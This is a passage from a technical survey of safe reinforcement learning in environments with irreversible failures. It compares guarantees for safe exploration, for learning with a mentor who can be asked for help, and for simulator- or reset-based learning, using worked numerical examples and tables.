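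The agent also chooses the plan to pass through informative states under at least one of the models. If the real path is close to that prediction, the agent gets the data it planned to collect. If not, the difference gives the agent information about how it moves.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent satisfies the constraints at every step. After a finite time it also performs close to the optimum, although the disturbances limit how exact its model can become. They measure performance over a fixed number of steps ahead, not as a long-run average. The agent can find a safe policy only if a continuous series of safe policies connects that policy to one the agent already knows.

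*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies systems that move continuously under unrestricted random noise. Its method needs at least one control known to be safe, and one that ends where an operator can reset the system. The agent learns to predict the system's movement, the probability that it is in the safe region, and the probability that a reset is possible. The need for resets is a real restriction. In the paper's own example, operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only before irreversible reactions begin.

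Their safety condition requires that at each moment the system is in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε. This is weaker than requiring the whole trajectory to stay in the region with that probability. If a different 1% of runs were outside the region at each of 100 moments, every run would be outside it once, yet the condition would hold with ε = 0.01. If failure is permanent, the two requirements are equivalent for a single trajectory, because a run that fails is still outside the region at the end. But the method uses many trajectories, and with ε = 0.01, 1,000 of them could include ten failures on average.

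| Work | Transitions | What the agent has at the start | Resets | What the safety claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Unknown | A belief about possible environments | No | Return after a recall, on average over the belief |
| Turchetta and colleagues, SafeMDP | Known, no chance | Safe states, smooth safety function | No | Every step, with high probability |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Unknown, no chance | Safe states, limits on how fast outcomes change | No | Every step, with certainty |
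| Zheng and Ratliff | Known | A safe policy that visits everything | No | Long-run average cost of each policy, with high probability |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Unknown, bounded noise | A safe set, smooth movement | No | Every step, with high probability |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Unknown, random | A safe control and a resettable one, smooth movement | Yes | Each moment separately |

### When the starting knowledge is wrong

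Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's belief. Suppose an agent has two routes home and believes that each is blocked with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Under this belief, it can get home with probability 0.99, which satisfies a safety level of 0.98. But if the same rockfall would block both routes, the true probability of getting home is 0.9. In their Martian experiment, the agent's belief treats the heights of different squares as independent, so it could be wrong in a similar way.

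If the starting region is unsafe, SafeMDP fails immediately because the agent is already in danger. Measurements may not correct the mistake, because the algorithm gives each starting state a confidence interval with the safety threshold as its lower bound, and later data can only narrow that interval. If the data lie clearly below the threshold, the interval becomes empty, and the published algorithm doesn't handle this case. If the starting states are safe but the agent can't travel between them, the proof that it can always return also fails.

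A jump in the safety function is harder to notice. In the example where SafeMDP certifies everything within 3 metres, suppose there is a crevasse one metre wide 2 metres away. SafeMDP certifies the crevasse as safe, and the agent may drive into it. The designer can protect against jumps by assuming a larger L. With L = 10 per metre, the same measurement certifies only 0.3 metres. This keeps the agent safe, but 0.3 metres is less than one square of the map, so the region doesn't grow and the agent learns nothing new.

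The "certain" guarantee of Bıyık and colleagues has the same weakness. If position 3.2 is icy, a jump of −2 from there might carry the robot far past position 1, and the robot would have certified position 3.2 without trying it. They note that overestimating the rates of change keeps the guarantee valid and only slows exploration.

C-UCRL, Zheng and Ratliff's method, tolerates a bad starting policy best because its costs are repairable. It runs that policy for only about √(2hT) steps in total. With h = 100 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 14,000 steps, or 1.4% of the run. Even if the starting policy exceeds the cost limit, the excess from these steps is of order √T, so its effect on the average cost shrinks as T grows.

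In Prajapat and colleagues' method, every plan ends in the set assumed to be safe, so no plan can be relied on if that assumption is wrong. Both 2025 methods also need an upper limit on how irregular the unknown functions are. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest overestimating this limit when it is unknown, which slows exploration. Overestimating it doesn't help if the function has a true jump, because no finite limit is large enough, or if the agent's initial control is unsafe.

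## What can be guaranteed if the learner can ask for help?

The robot in front of the door could ask a mentor who knows what is behind it. But a robot that works for years faces many such choices, and asking at every step would save the mentor no work. A useful guarantee therefore requires that the learner fail hardly more often than the mentor would, and that the share of steps on which it asks for help shrink to zero as the run gets longer.

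### Why the total risk has to shrink

Plaut and colleagues (2024) study only survival. On each step, the learner observes an input and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor's fixed policy would do. The probability that action a avoids catastrophe on input x at step t, given no earlier catastrophe, is μ_t(x,a). The learner's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities over all T steps. Its regret is the mentor's product on the same inputs minus its own.

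Ordinary theory requires only that regret grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, and that requirement is far too weak here. Suppose a learner's hazard is 1/√T on every step. The hazards sum to √T, which grows more slowly than T. But with T = 10,000, the hazard is 0.01 per step, and the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is about 2 in 10^44. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as T grows.

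Cumulative risk can't shrink during a run, so this is possible only if the learner knows T in advance and takes more care when T is larger. For example, a hazard of T^(−5/4) per step adds up to T^(−1/4) over T steps, which is 0.1 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.01 for a run of 100 million.

### When a mentor isn't enough

The learner also needs some way to apply an answer to inputs it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

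|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Copying the mentor's action from a similar input is almost as safe as asking again. For example, an X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot probably calls for the same treatment as one with a 3 mm spot.

Even with this assumption, any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T has worst-case regret that approaches 1. In the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

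To prove this, Plaut and colleagues draw inputs at random from a line and divide the line into sections. In each section, one of two actions has no hazard. The other's hazard is zero at the edges of the section and highest in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking the assumption, and an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

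Suppose L = 1, the run lasts 100 million steps, and the learner asks 10,000 questions. With a million sections, the hazard of the wrong action never exceeds one in 2 million. But the learner asks no questions in at least 99% of the sections, so it can only guess there. It guesses wrong about 50 million times, at an average hazard of one in 4 million, so its chance of survival is about 4 in a million. The result holds even if the learner knows L and every input in advance.

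### Mentors whose policy can be learned

In this construction, the mentor's policy can be any pattern of safe actions across the sections. The learner does much better if it knows a simpler class of policies that contains the mentor's. For example, if the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some cutoff, every answer narrows the range of possible cutoffs.

The VC dimension is a standard measure of how rich a class of two-action policies is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The cutoff policies have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff makes the mentor brake for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. The VC dimension of the class in the negative result equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

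Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are random enough. "Random enough" means that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension instead. This condition is stricter, and even the class of cutoff policies on an interval fails it.

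Either condition also makes a class learnable in the ordinary online setting, where no mistake is fatal. The possibility of catastrophe therefore doesn't make learning impossible, as long as the learner can ask for help and the answers apply to other situations.

### From survival to reward

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may earn no reward. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible moves and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this. Their environments are multichain and may have infinitely many states, since a real agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when each runs for T steps from the same starting state. The learner begins with no data and never uses the rewards.

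The proof consists of three reductions, each of which carries a guarantee for one problem over to a harder one.

The reductions start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action on every step and is always told the correct action afterwards. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm makes on the order of d log k + 1/σ mistakes in k steps. In the first reduction, the learner asks for help at random, on k of the T steps on average, and trains only on those steps. These steps are a random sample of the run, so the expected number of mistakes over the whole run is T/k times the expected number in the sample.

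The second reduction limits the damage from each mistake. Before the learner follows its prediction, it looks for a state within distance ε where it asked because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If it finds none, it asks again and does as the mentor would. If it finds one, local generalization ensures that even a wrong prediction raises the hazard by at most Lε. Therefore

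extra risk ≤ Lε × number of mistakes.

A smaller ε makes mistakes less dangerous but requires more questions. If the states fill an n-dimensional region of fixed size, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε^n answers to cover it.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns reward. It splits the regret into two sums over the run:

- State-based regret is the reward for the mentor's action in the mentor's state, minus the reward for the mentor's action in the learner's state.
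- Action-based regret is the reward for the mentor's action in the learner's state, minus the reward for the learner's own action there.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner that has gone to hell while the mentor is in heaven accumulates no further action-based regret, because no action in hell is better than another. But its state-based regret grows by 1 on every step.

The action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. To bound the state-based regret, Plaut and colleagues reuse the result about catastrophe. The learner never observes which events count as catastrophes, so the same bound holds if other events replace them. Here the replacement event is that the next state is outside a given set, which can be any set of states. This requires the transition probabilities to carry over between similar states in the same way as the hazards did.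 On every step, the probability that the learner is in a given set then differs from the mentor's probability by at most the extra risk, R. This difference lowers the expected reward by at most R per step, or RT over the run.

### The final bound in numbers

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The regret is then of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

and the number of questions grows with the same power of T. It also grows with the nth power of the largest distance between visited states. The table shows both for a run of 100 million steps with L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

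| Quantity | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, k | 1 million | 43 million |
| Distance that counts as familiar, ε | 0.0001 | 0.19 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2.3 |
| Extra risk of catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 1 million | 43 million |

In one dimension, the learner asks for help on about 1% of steps and, before the logarithm is included, adds about 1% to the mentor's risk. With d = 1, the logarithm multiplies the mistakes by about 14, which raises the bound on the extra risk to about 14%. In ten dimensions, the learner asks on almost half of all steps, and bringing the extra risk down to 1% would take a run of 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could help, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions.

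The 2024 algorithm has an extra risk of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. In one dimension, over the same run, that is an extra risk of about 0.002 and about 4.6 million questions.

The 2025 algorithm isn't practical yet. One version keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the mentor's class. The approximation can contain up to (41T)^d policies, which for the run in the table is about 4 billion if d = 1 and 10^19 if d = 2.

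The learner also has to know T to choose k and ε. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove this requirement. The learner plans for a short run, and each time the run outlasts the plan, it starts again with a plan twice as long. This works for totals that are allowed to grow, but it doesn't seem to work for the risk of catastrophe, because the risk from the first short block stays in the total however long the run becomes. If failure is permanent, a fixed chance of failing early reduces the expected reward by a fixed share.

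### What the mentor's record means for a cost limit

Although the theorem contains no cost limit, the learner uses neither rewards nor costs, so the bound on regret still holds if we replace the reward with one minus the cost. In one dimension, the learner's expected total cost therefore exceeds the mentor's by at most order T^(3/4). If the mentor keeps its average cost within the threshold τ, the learner's expected cumulative violation is sublinear in T, even in an environment with permanent failures.

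For an absorbing failure state that costs 1 per step, with no other costs, the long-run average cost equals the ruin probability. The bound on where the learner can be then gives, for a run of T steps,

mentor's ruin probability − R ≤ learner's ruin probability ≤ mentor's ruin probability + R.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the mentor fails in 0.4% of runs. The extra risk may then be at most 0.006. Keeping it that low in one dimension requires about 770 million steps if L = 1 and we again ignore constants and logarithms. If the mentor fails in 2% of runs, a longer run doesn't help, because the learner's ruin probability approaches 2%.

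This makes the guarantee empty if the mentor is bound to fail. Even a mentor who always goes slow can't keep a robot with a slow-action hazard of 0.0001 working for 100 million steps, so any behaviour satisfies the guarantee over a run of that length. Plaut and colleagues reply that anyone who deploys AI where the stakes are high should provide a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to build the application if no such mentor exists. They add that their bounds include rates, which still limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe.

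### A learner that can outperform its mentor

The learner of Plaut and colleagues ignores rewards, so it can't detect that the mentor could do better. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that a learner can come close to the best possible reward even if its advisor doesn't. In every state, the advisor must take only actions that don't reduce the best attainable long-run reward, and it must take an optimal action with a probability above some minimum p.

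Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each specifying the transition probabilities and the advisor's behaviour. It picks a policy at regular intervals by posterior sampling, the method Provodin and colleagues use. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action in that state. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never takes an unsafe one. Otherwise the learner delegates the step to the advisor and updates its beliefs. It removes hypotheses whose probability falls below a cutoff.

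For example, suppose the robot in the room gives equal odds to the workshop and the shaft. In the workshop world, the advisor goes through the door with probability 0.1 each time the robot delegates. In the shaft world, the advisor always stays. After the advisor has stayed 44 times in a row, the probability of the workshop is below 1%. With a cutoff of 1%, the robot then discards the workshop hypothesis and stays for good without asking again. In the workshop world, the robot wrongly stays in about one run in a hundred, and Kosoy's bound includes a term for such errors.

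The advisor's choices show which actions are safe, and the learner works out for itself which safe action is best. If every action is safe, even an advisor who chooses at random qualifies. Always delegating to that advisor would lose a fixed share of the reward, but the learner's loss shrinks to zero as it looks further ahead.

Kosoy measures reward with a discount factor γ. The average loss per step is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with small probability. If 1 − γ is 10^(−8), the learner looks about 100 million steps ahead, loses about 0.01 per step, and delegates about 100 times. The bound on the loss also grows like N^(3/2) for N hypotheses, so the guarantee is useful only for a short list of hypotheses. With N = 100, this factor is 1,000, and the bound is uninformative at that horizon.

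Kosoy's model defines "safe" in terms of reward, and pursuing reward can conflict with a cost limit. In the three-state example with a 9% limit on ruin, an advisor who tries counts as safe because trying is the only way to earn reward. But a learner that follows the best policy for reward exceeds the limit.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner request roll-outs, which are trial runs from its current state, instead of an action. Their regret bound depends on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be in the environment. According to Plaut and colleagues, both the regret and the number of roll-outs can grow in proportion to T in the worst case. Maillard and colleagues' bound and Kosoy's both assume finitely many states, so the learner could ask about every state in a long enough run.

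### Pessimism about events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of finitely many states without requiring a measure of similarity. Their agent is Bayesian and considers a countable set of world-models, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. It adds models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

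Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. At each step, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the value of the mentor's policy in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

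The comparison of values starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so a robot at the bottom of the shaft could satisfy it. A separate theorem provides the protection. Take any event that has never happened, such as the robot's destruction, and suppose that recognising it isn't too hard computationally. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own action is at most

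(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a second world that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent can't rule out this second world before the event, and the world's probability stays at c times that of the true world. If β is close enough to 1, the second world is among those the agent considers. Any policy that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or defers.

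This works even if the designers can't describe the event, but it may require extreme pessimism. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, keeping the probability below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could lead the first part of the run, so the agent starts with a much higher w. They acknowledge that they have no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent and no bounds for finite runs.

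| Work | Environment | Reward guarantee | Use of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillard and colleagues | Finitely many states | Depends on how bad irreversible actions are | Roll-outs, linear in T at worst |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Close to the optimum | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) delegations |
| Cohen and Hutter | Countable set of world-models | At least the mentor's in the limit | Probability goes to zero |
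| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Infinitely many states, similar ones alike | Close to the mentor's | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions |

### Mentors who err, answer late or miss a trap

If the mentor misjudges a whole type of situation, the learner copies the error, but the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues still holds because the mentor would have failed too. Their model does not cover isolated mistakes. The learner may repeat one in similar states where the mentor would have acted correctly, and local generalization assumes that such copying is nearly harmless.

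Comparing the learner with the mentor can also make a high risk look acceptable. Suppose each of the mentor's decisions has an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying the robot. If the learner asks a million questions, the mentor's answers destroy the robot in 63% of runs. The learner still does better than the mentor would alone, because the mentor would make 100 million decisions and almost always destroy the robot.

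The theorems don't cover a mentor who answers late. In the models of Plaut, Kosoy, and Cohen and Hutter, the mentor answers within the same step and the environment doesn't change in the meantime. Plaut and colleagues mention a human driver who takes over from an autonomous car. If the driver needs two seconds to react, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. A robot that can pause safely loses only time, but one that can't pause has to ask before it enters the dangerous situation.

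Mentors may also fail to recognise a trap. Cohen and Hutter raise this objection to systems in which a mentor watches and intervenes, since people may not see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Cohen and Hutter's own agent needs a mentor who doesn't cause the disaster, even if the mentor can't foresee it. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, if it is feasible to compute which actions those are.

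Permitted actions can still add up to something the mentor wouldn't have done. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often. Suppose the event to avoid is that an observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased towards heads. A mentor acting alone would rarely cause this event, but with the agent it happens with probability one, however pessimistic the agent is. The theorem still holds, because the mentor may make the choice that finally convinces the observer. The agent's earlier choices can therefore make ruin more likely than it would be with the mentor alone, even if the mentor takes the final step.

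## What can be learned if failures happen in a simulator or can be reset?

If a robot's fast action has a 0.001 chance of wrecking it each time, testing that action 3,000 times will probably wreck the robot. The same test in a simulator uses 3,000 samples and does no damage. A learner with a simulator can find near-optimal policies that satisfy a cost constraint, even in environments with regions it can't leave. Whether those policies are safe in the real world depends on the simulator's accuracy, because an error too small to notice on one step can make failure almost certain over a long life.

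### A failure that costs one sample

A generative model is a simulator that takes any state and action the learner chooses and samples a next state from the true transition probabilities. The learner doesn't have to reach a state before querying it. If a query ends in the failed state F, the learner has used up only one sample, and its next query can start from any state.

The learner isn't doing its job while it samples, so regret is no longer the natural measure. The theorems are about how many samples it needs to find an ε-optimal policy, whose average reward is within ε of the best from every starting state. For the robot in the room with a door, one query shows whether there is a workshop or a shaft behind it.

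Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, note that low regret is impossible in general environments because the agent may get trapped, and they study the simulator setting for this reason. Their learner samples every state-action pair equally often, treats the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities, and plans with a discount factor close to 1. In a weakly communicating MDP with S states and A actions, it needs about

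SAH/ε²

samples, where H is the bias span of an optimal policy. The robot with ten-step repairs has a span of about 10, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 1,000 samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For general MDPs, including those with permanent failures, the number becomes

SA(B + H)/ε².

The new quantity B bounds the expected time spent in transient states. It is the largest expected number of steps, over all deterministic stationary policies and starting states, until the process enters one of the policy's recurrent classes.

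### Why the time in transient states matters

The robot that can't be repaired has H = 0. Its best policy is always to go slow, which earns exactly 0.5 on every step from W and 0 on every step from F, so starting in either state brings no gain or loss relative to that state's own average. If a bound depended only on H, this robot would seem very easy to learn about.

But the learner needs about 1,000 samples of the fast action to see one failure, and until then, going fast looks twice as good as going slow. Zurek and Chen use almost the same example to show why H isn't enough. Here B is 1,000, because a robot that always goes fast stays in W for 1,000 steps on average.

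B also determines how far ahead the learner has to plan. Even given the exact hazard, a planner with discount factor γ would go fast unless its horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeded about 1,000 steps. Zurek and Chen set 1 − γ to ε/(12(B + H)). For this robot and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, that gives a horizon of about 120,000 steps.

A weakly communicating MDP can also have a large B, but this does no harm because the learner can still reach the best long-run average from wherever the process settles. But if some regions can't be left, an action in a transient state may determine the average reward for the rest of the run.

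The factor 1/ε² arises because the learner must compare exits. Suppose an action has an effect once in B tries on average, and then leads to a good region with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.5 + ε. The learner must see on the order of 1/ε² effects to tell the two cases apart, and each takes about B tries. Zurek and Chen prove that no algorithm can use fewer than B/ε² samples per pair in every environment, apart from logarithmic factors. For the robot and an accuracy of 0.1, B/ε² is 100,000.

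The learner has to know upper limits on B and H in advance. For the robot, an upper limit of 1,000 on B implies that the hazard of the fast action is either zero or at least 0.001. The designer must therefore already know that no action has a tiny but nonzero hazard. Sampling may not supply such limits, because Zurek and Chen prove that for any number of samples, there are two four-state environments that the learner can't reliably tell apart, even though one has a span of 1 and the other has an arbitrarily large span.

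### Adding a limit on cost

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, extend these results to problems with an average-cost constraint. Their bounds include B, so they also cover environments with regions that can't be left. They consider two goals:

- Under relaxed feasibility, the learned policy may exceed the threshold by up to ε. This takes about SA(B + H)/ε² samples.
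- Under strict feasibility, the policy may not exceed it at all. This takes about SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²) samples, where ζ is the Slater gap, the most by which any policy can stay below the threshold.

The extra factor comes from the safety margin. Tightening the threshold, as Chen and colleagues do, can reduce reward by up to 1/ζ units per unit of slack, so a learner that may lose only ε of reward can use a slack of about εζ. It must then estimate the average cost to that accuracy, which puts (εζ)² in the denominator. Wei and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the strict case.

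Here H is the largest bias span of any policy, including policies that aren't optimal. For the robot without repair, always going fast has a span of 1,000, so B + H is 2,000. The maximum presumably covers only deterministic policies, since a robot that goes fast with probability x per step has a cost-bias span of 1,000/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

With a threshold of 0.01, relaxed feasibility at ε = 0.1 is useless because it allows a ruin probability of 11%. At ε = 0.001, the limit on that probability is 1.1%, and the learner needs about 2 billion samples per pair. Strict feasibility with ζ = 0.01 also needs about 2 billion if the learner may lose 0.1 in average reward.

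The algorithm solves a series of unconstrained problems, adjusting the weight on cost, and returns a lottery over the resulting policies. Even the strict guarantee therefore applies only before a policy is drawn, as with the earlier lottery between trying and waiting.

### Avoiding a place, or returning to it forever

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) replaces average reward with the probability of visiting a set of states infinitely often. For example, a robot may have to maximise the probability that it keeps servicing certain places, while holding the probability that it keeps returning to its charger above a set minimum. The learner queries a simulator one state-action pair at a time, so it never runs a trajectory that would need a reset.

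Permanent failure is a special case in which the robot must avoid an absorbing set. If the reward is 1 for each step outside that set, the average reward is one minus the ruin probability, by the earlier identity. Wagner and colleagues prove that the bias span for such a reward is at most B, so the bound no longer depends on H. To maximise the probability of reaching one absorbing set while limiting the probability of entering another, the learner needs about B/ε² samples per pair.

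The general recurrence problem takes about

1/p + B/ε²

samples per pair. Here p is the smallest positive probability of a move inside a region where the process can stay forever while still reaching every state. In one of their examples, the first action leads to the target with probability 1/2. The second leads to a region where a move to the target has probability β. If β is zero, the process never visits the target there. If β is positive, however small, the process visits it infinitely often with probability one. Every policy settles within two steps in either case, so B doesn't capture the difficulty. Average reward is easier to learn because it gives very rare visits almost no weight.

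If B and p are unknown, Wagner and colleagues run the algorithm repeatedly on growing sets of samples, guessing that B is at most N^(1/4) after N samples per pair. The violation then goes to zero in the limit. For the robot with B = 1,000, the guess becomes correct after 10^12 samples per pair, but the learner can't tell when this has happened.

### Learning methods for multichain environments

Yu and Heidt assume that the learner knows the transition graph, which lists the states that each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. Their algorithm uses the graph to divide the environment into transient states and regions in which the learner can move freely. It learns the best average reward inside each region, then learns whether to stay there or leave through a particular exit.

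For the robot that can't be repaired, the regions are F alone and W with only the slow action. Going fast is an exit from W, and the only other region is F, so the graph shows that a robot that keeps going fast will end up in F. A robot that doesn't know whether its hazard is 0 or 0.001 has to find this out. Even with the graph, the algorithm has to learn that staying in W earns 0.5 and F earns nothing.

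Yu and Heidt prove that the estimates converge to the best average reward and that the policy becomes optimal after a finite time, but they don't bound that time. The data can come from a simulator or from real runs. They point out that several runs may be necessary because a single run might not reach every relevant part of the environment. The method has no cost constraint, and a cost penalty can't always replace one, as the three-state example showed.

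Policy gradient methods adjust action probabilities in small steps to increase reward. Lee and Ryu extend them to multichain MDPs, using either a known model or a simulator, again without a constraint on cost. They consider only policies that give every action a positive probability, because all such policies have the same recurrent and transient states. They guarantee that the learned policy comes within ε of the best of these.

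This comparison is too weak for the robot without repair. Every policy in the class eventually breaks the robot, so they all have an average reward of zero and count as optimal. Always going slow earns an average of 0.5, but that policy is outside the class. The restriction does no harm in the workshop world, where a robot that sometimes tries the door ends up in the workshop and can then earn close to 1 per step.

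### Finding unsafe actions by failing

If any positive hazard is unacceptable, the learner only needs to find out which actions are ever unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that the learner can do this with a limited number of failures, however long the run lasts.

They begin with a set of machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown positive probability. The learner tries machines and discards each one the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe machine, and it uses an unsafe one 1/μ times on average before discarding it, where μ is the machine's probability of damage. If two machines out of ten are unsafe with a damage probability of at least 0.01, and the learner picks uniformly among those left, it finds both within about 1,080 tries on average, with two failures in total.

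In an MDP, an action can be unsafe because of what it leads to later. The learner marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state in which every action already has a mark. It never samples a marked pair again, so each pair causes damage at most once. The expected number of samples until the learner has found every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) × (SA/ρ) × log(SA + 1),

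where L is the longest delay before damage can show and ρ is a lower limit on the positive transition probabilities. For the robot with ρ = 0.001 and a delay of one step, this is about 13,000 samples. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose.

They also consider the case where a small probability of damage is acceptable, so the learner can't discard a machine after one failure. Suppose the learner wants to reject machines whose damage probability is above 1%, and to wrongly reject at most 5% of those below 0.5%. It may need about 1,540 tries to reject a machine just above 1%, and about 15 of those tries would cause damage.

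All of this requires the learner to be able to continue after a failure. Castellano and colleagues say that unsafe events are unavoidable during training, and their MDP algorithm can query any state-action pair after a failure. If the first failure were permanent, a single robot would identify one unsafe action and have no chance to avoid it later. The method suits simulators, replaceable test robots, and robots whose damage can be repaired.

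The learner also can't tell when it has finished unless the designer knows a lower limit on the positive hazards, much like the upper limit on B.

| Work | Constraint | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurek and Chen, 2024 | None | Simulator | ε-optimal after about SA(B + H)/ε² samples |
| Wei and colleagues | Expected average cost | Simulator | About SA(B + H)/ε² samples, or 1/ζ² times as many for no violation |
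| Wagner and colleagues | Probability of avoiding or revisiting a set | Simulator | About SA(1/p + B/ε²) samples, without 1/p for absorbing sets |
| Yu and Heidt | None | Transition graph, plus a simulator or several runs | Optimal after an unspecified finite time |
| Lee and Ryu | None | Known model or simulator | Close to the best policy that uses every action |
| Castellano and colleagues | No damage, or a fixed number of damaging events | Queries of any pair | Finds all unsafe pairs in finite expected time |

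### Human resets as a limited resource

Without a simulator that can be set to any state, a person can return the robot to its starting state, but each reset takes that person's time. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, say that resets usually happen every 100 to 1,000 steps. They consider it reasonable to arrange one every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or once every few hours or days. In their tests, both standard methods and methods designed to work without resets performed poorly and often got stuck in part of the environment.

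They model an intervention as a fixed probability, on every step, of returning to the start. With a single starting state, this makes any finite MDP unichain, because the process keeps returning to that state under every policy. The unichain theory then applies even to a robot that can't get out of F by itself.

But if resets are rare, the robot stays in F for a long time before a reset repairs it. If the robot always goes fast and a reset comes every 1,000 steps on average, it spends half its time in F. With a reset every 100,000 steps, it spends 99% of its time there. Meeting a threshold of 0.01 would take a reset about every ten steps.

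Sharma and colleagues therefore let the agent request an intervention in environments where some states are irreversible, as when a robot arm pushes an object out of its reach. Suppose help arrives ten steps after a failure on average. A robot that always goes fast then meets the threshold, but it uses one reset per 1,010 steps. If a person is willing to provide only one reset per 100,000 steps, the robot can go fast on about 1% of its working steps.

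A fixed number of resets also limits what the robot can learn. With 100 resets, it can go fast for about 100,000 steps and estimate the hazard of going fast to within roughly 10%. Resets don't help if a failure destroys something no one can restore.

### From the simulator to the real robot

Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator's probability of any set of next states is within ε of the real probability. Run the same policy in both, from the same starting state. As long as the two runs are in the same state, one can draw their next states jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that they differ at any point in n steps is therefore at most nε. Until they differ, either both robots have failed or neither has. So

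real ruin probability over n steps ≤ simulated ruin probability over n steps + nε.

This bound holds for every policy, including those that count steps, and is close to the best possible. If the slow action's hazard is zero in the simulator but 0.0001 in reality, the bound on the extra ruin probability over 100 steps is 1%, and the true figure is 0.995%. Over 10,000 steps the bound rises to 100%, which is uninformative, but the true figure is already 63%.

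A long deployment needs an extremely accurate simulator. Suppose a policy has a ruin probability of 0.5% in the simulator and the limit is 1% over a million real steps. The simulator's error per step can then be at most 5 in a billion. Ruling out a larger hazard at 95% confidence would take about 600 million real tries of each action without a failure. Extra simulator queries don't help, because 2 billion samples measure the simulator's hazard very precisely but give no information about a hazard it lacks.

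An average-cost guarantee from a simulator may not hold in reality at all. If the simulator rounds a tiny chance of permanent failure at each step down to zero, always going slow has an average cost of 0 in the simulator and 1 in reality. The bound nε doesn't prevent this, because n grows without limit in the long-run average while ε stays fixed. If failures were repaired quickly, the same error would barely change the average cost.

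A more accurate simulator reduces the loss per step but can leave the total loss unchanged. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, bound a policy's loss by two terms. One covers the policy's long-run behaviour within the regions where it settles. The other is the expected number of actions that lower the best attainable average, multiplied by the most that any one of them lowers it.

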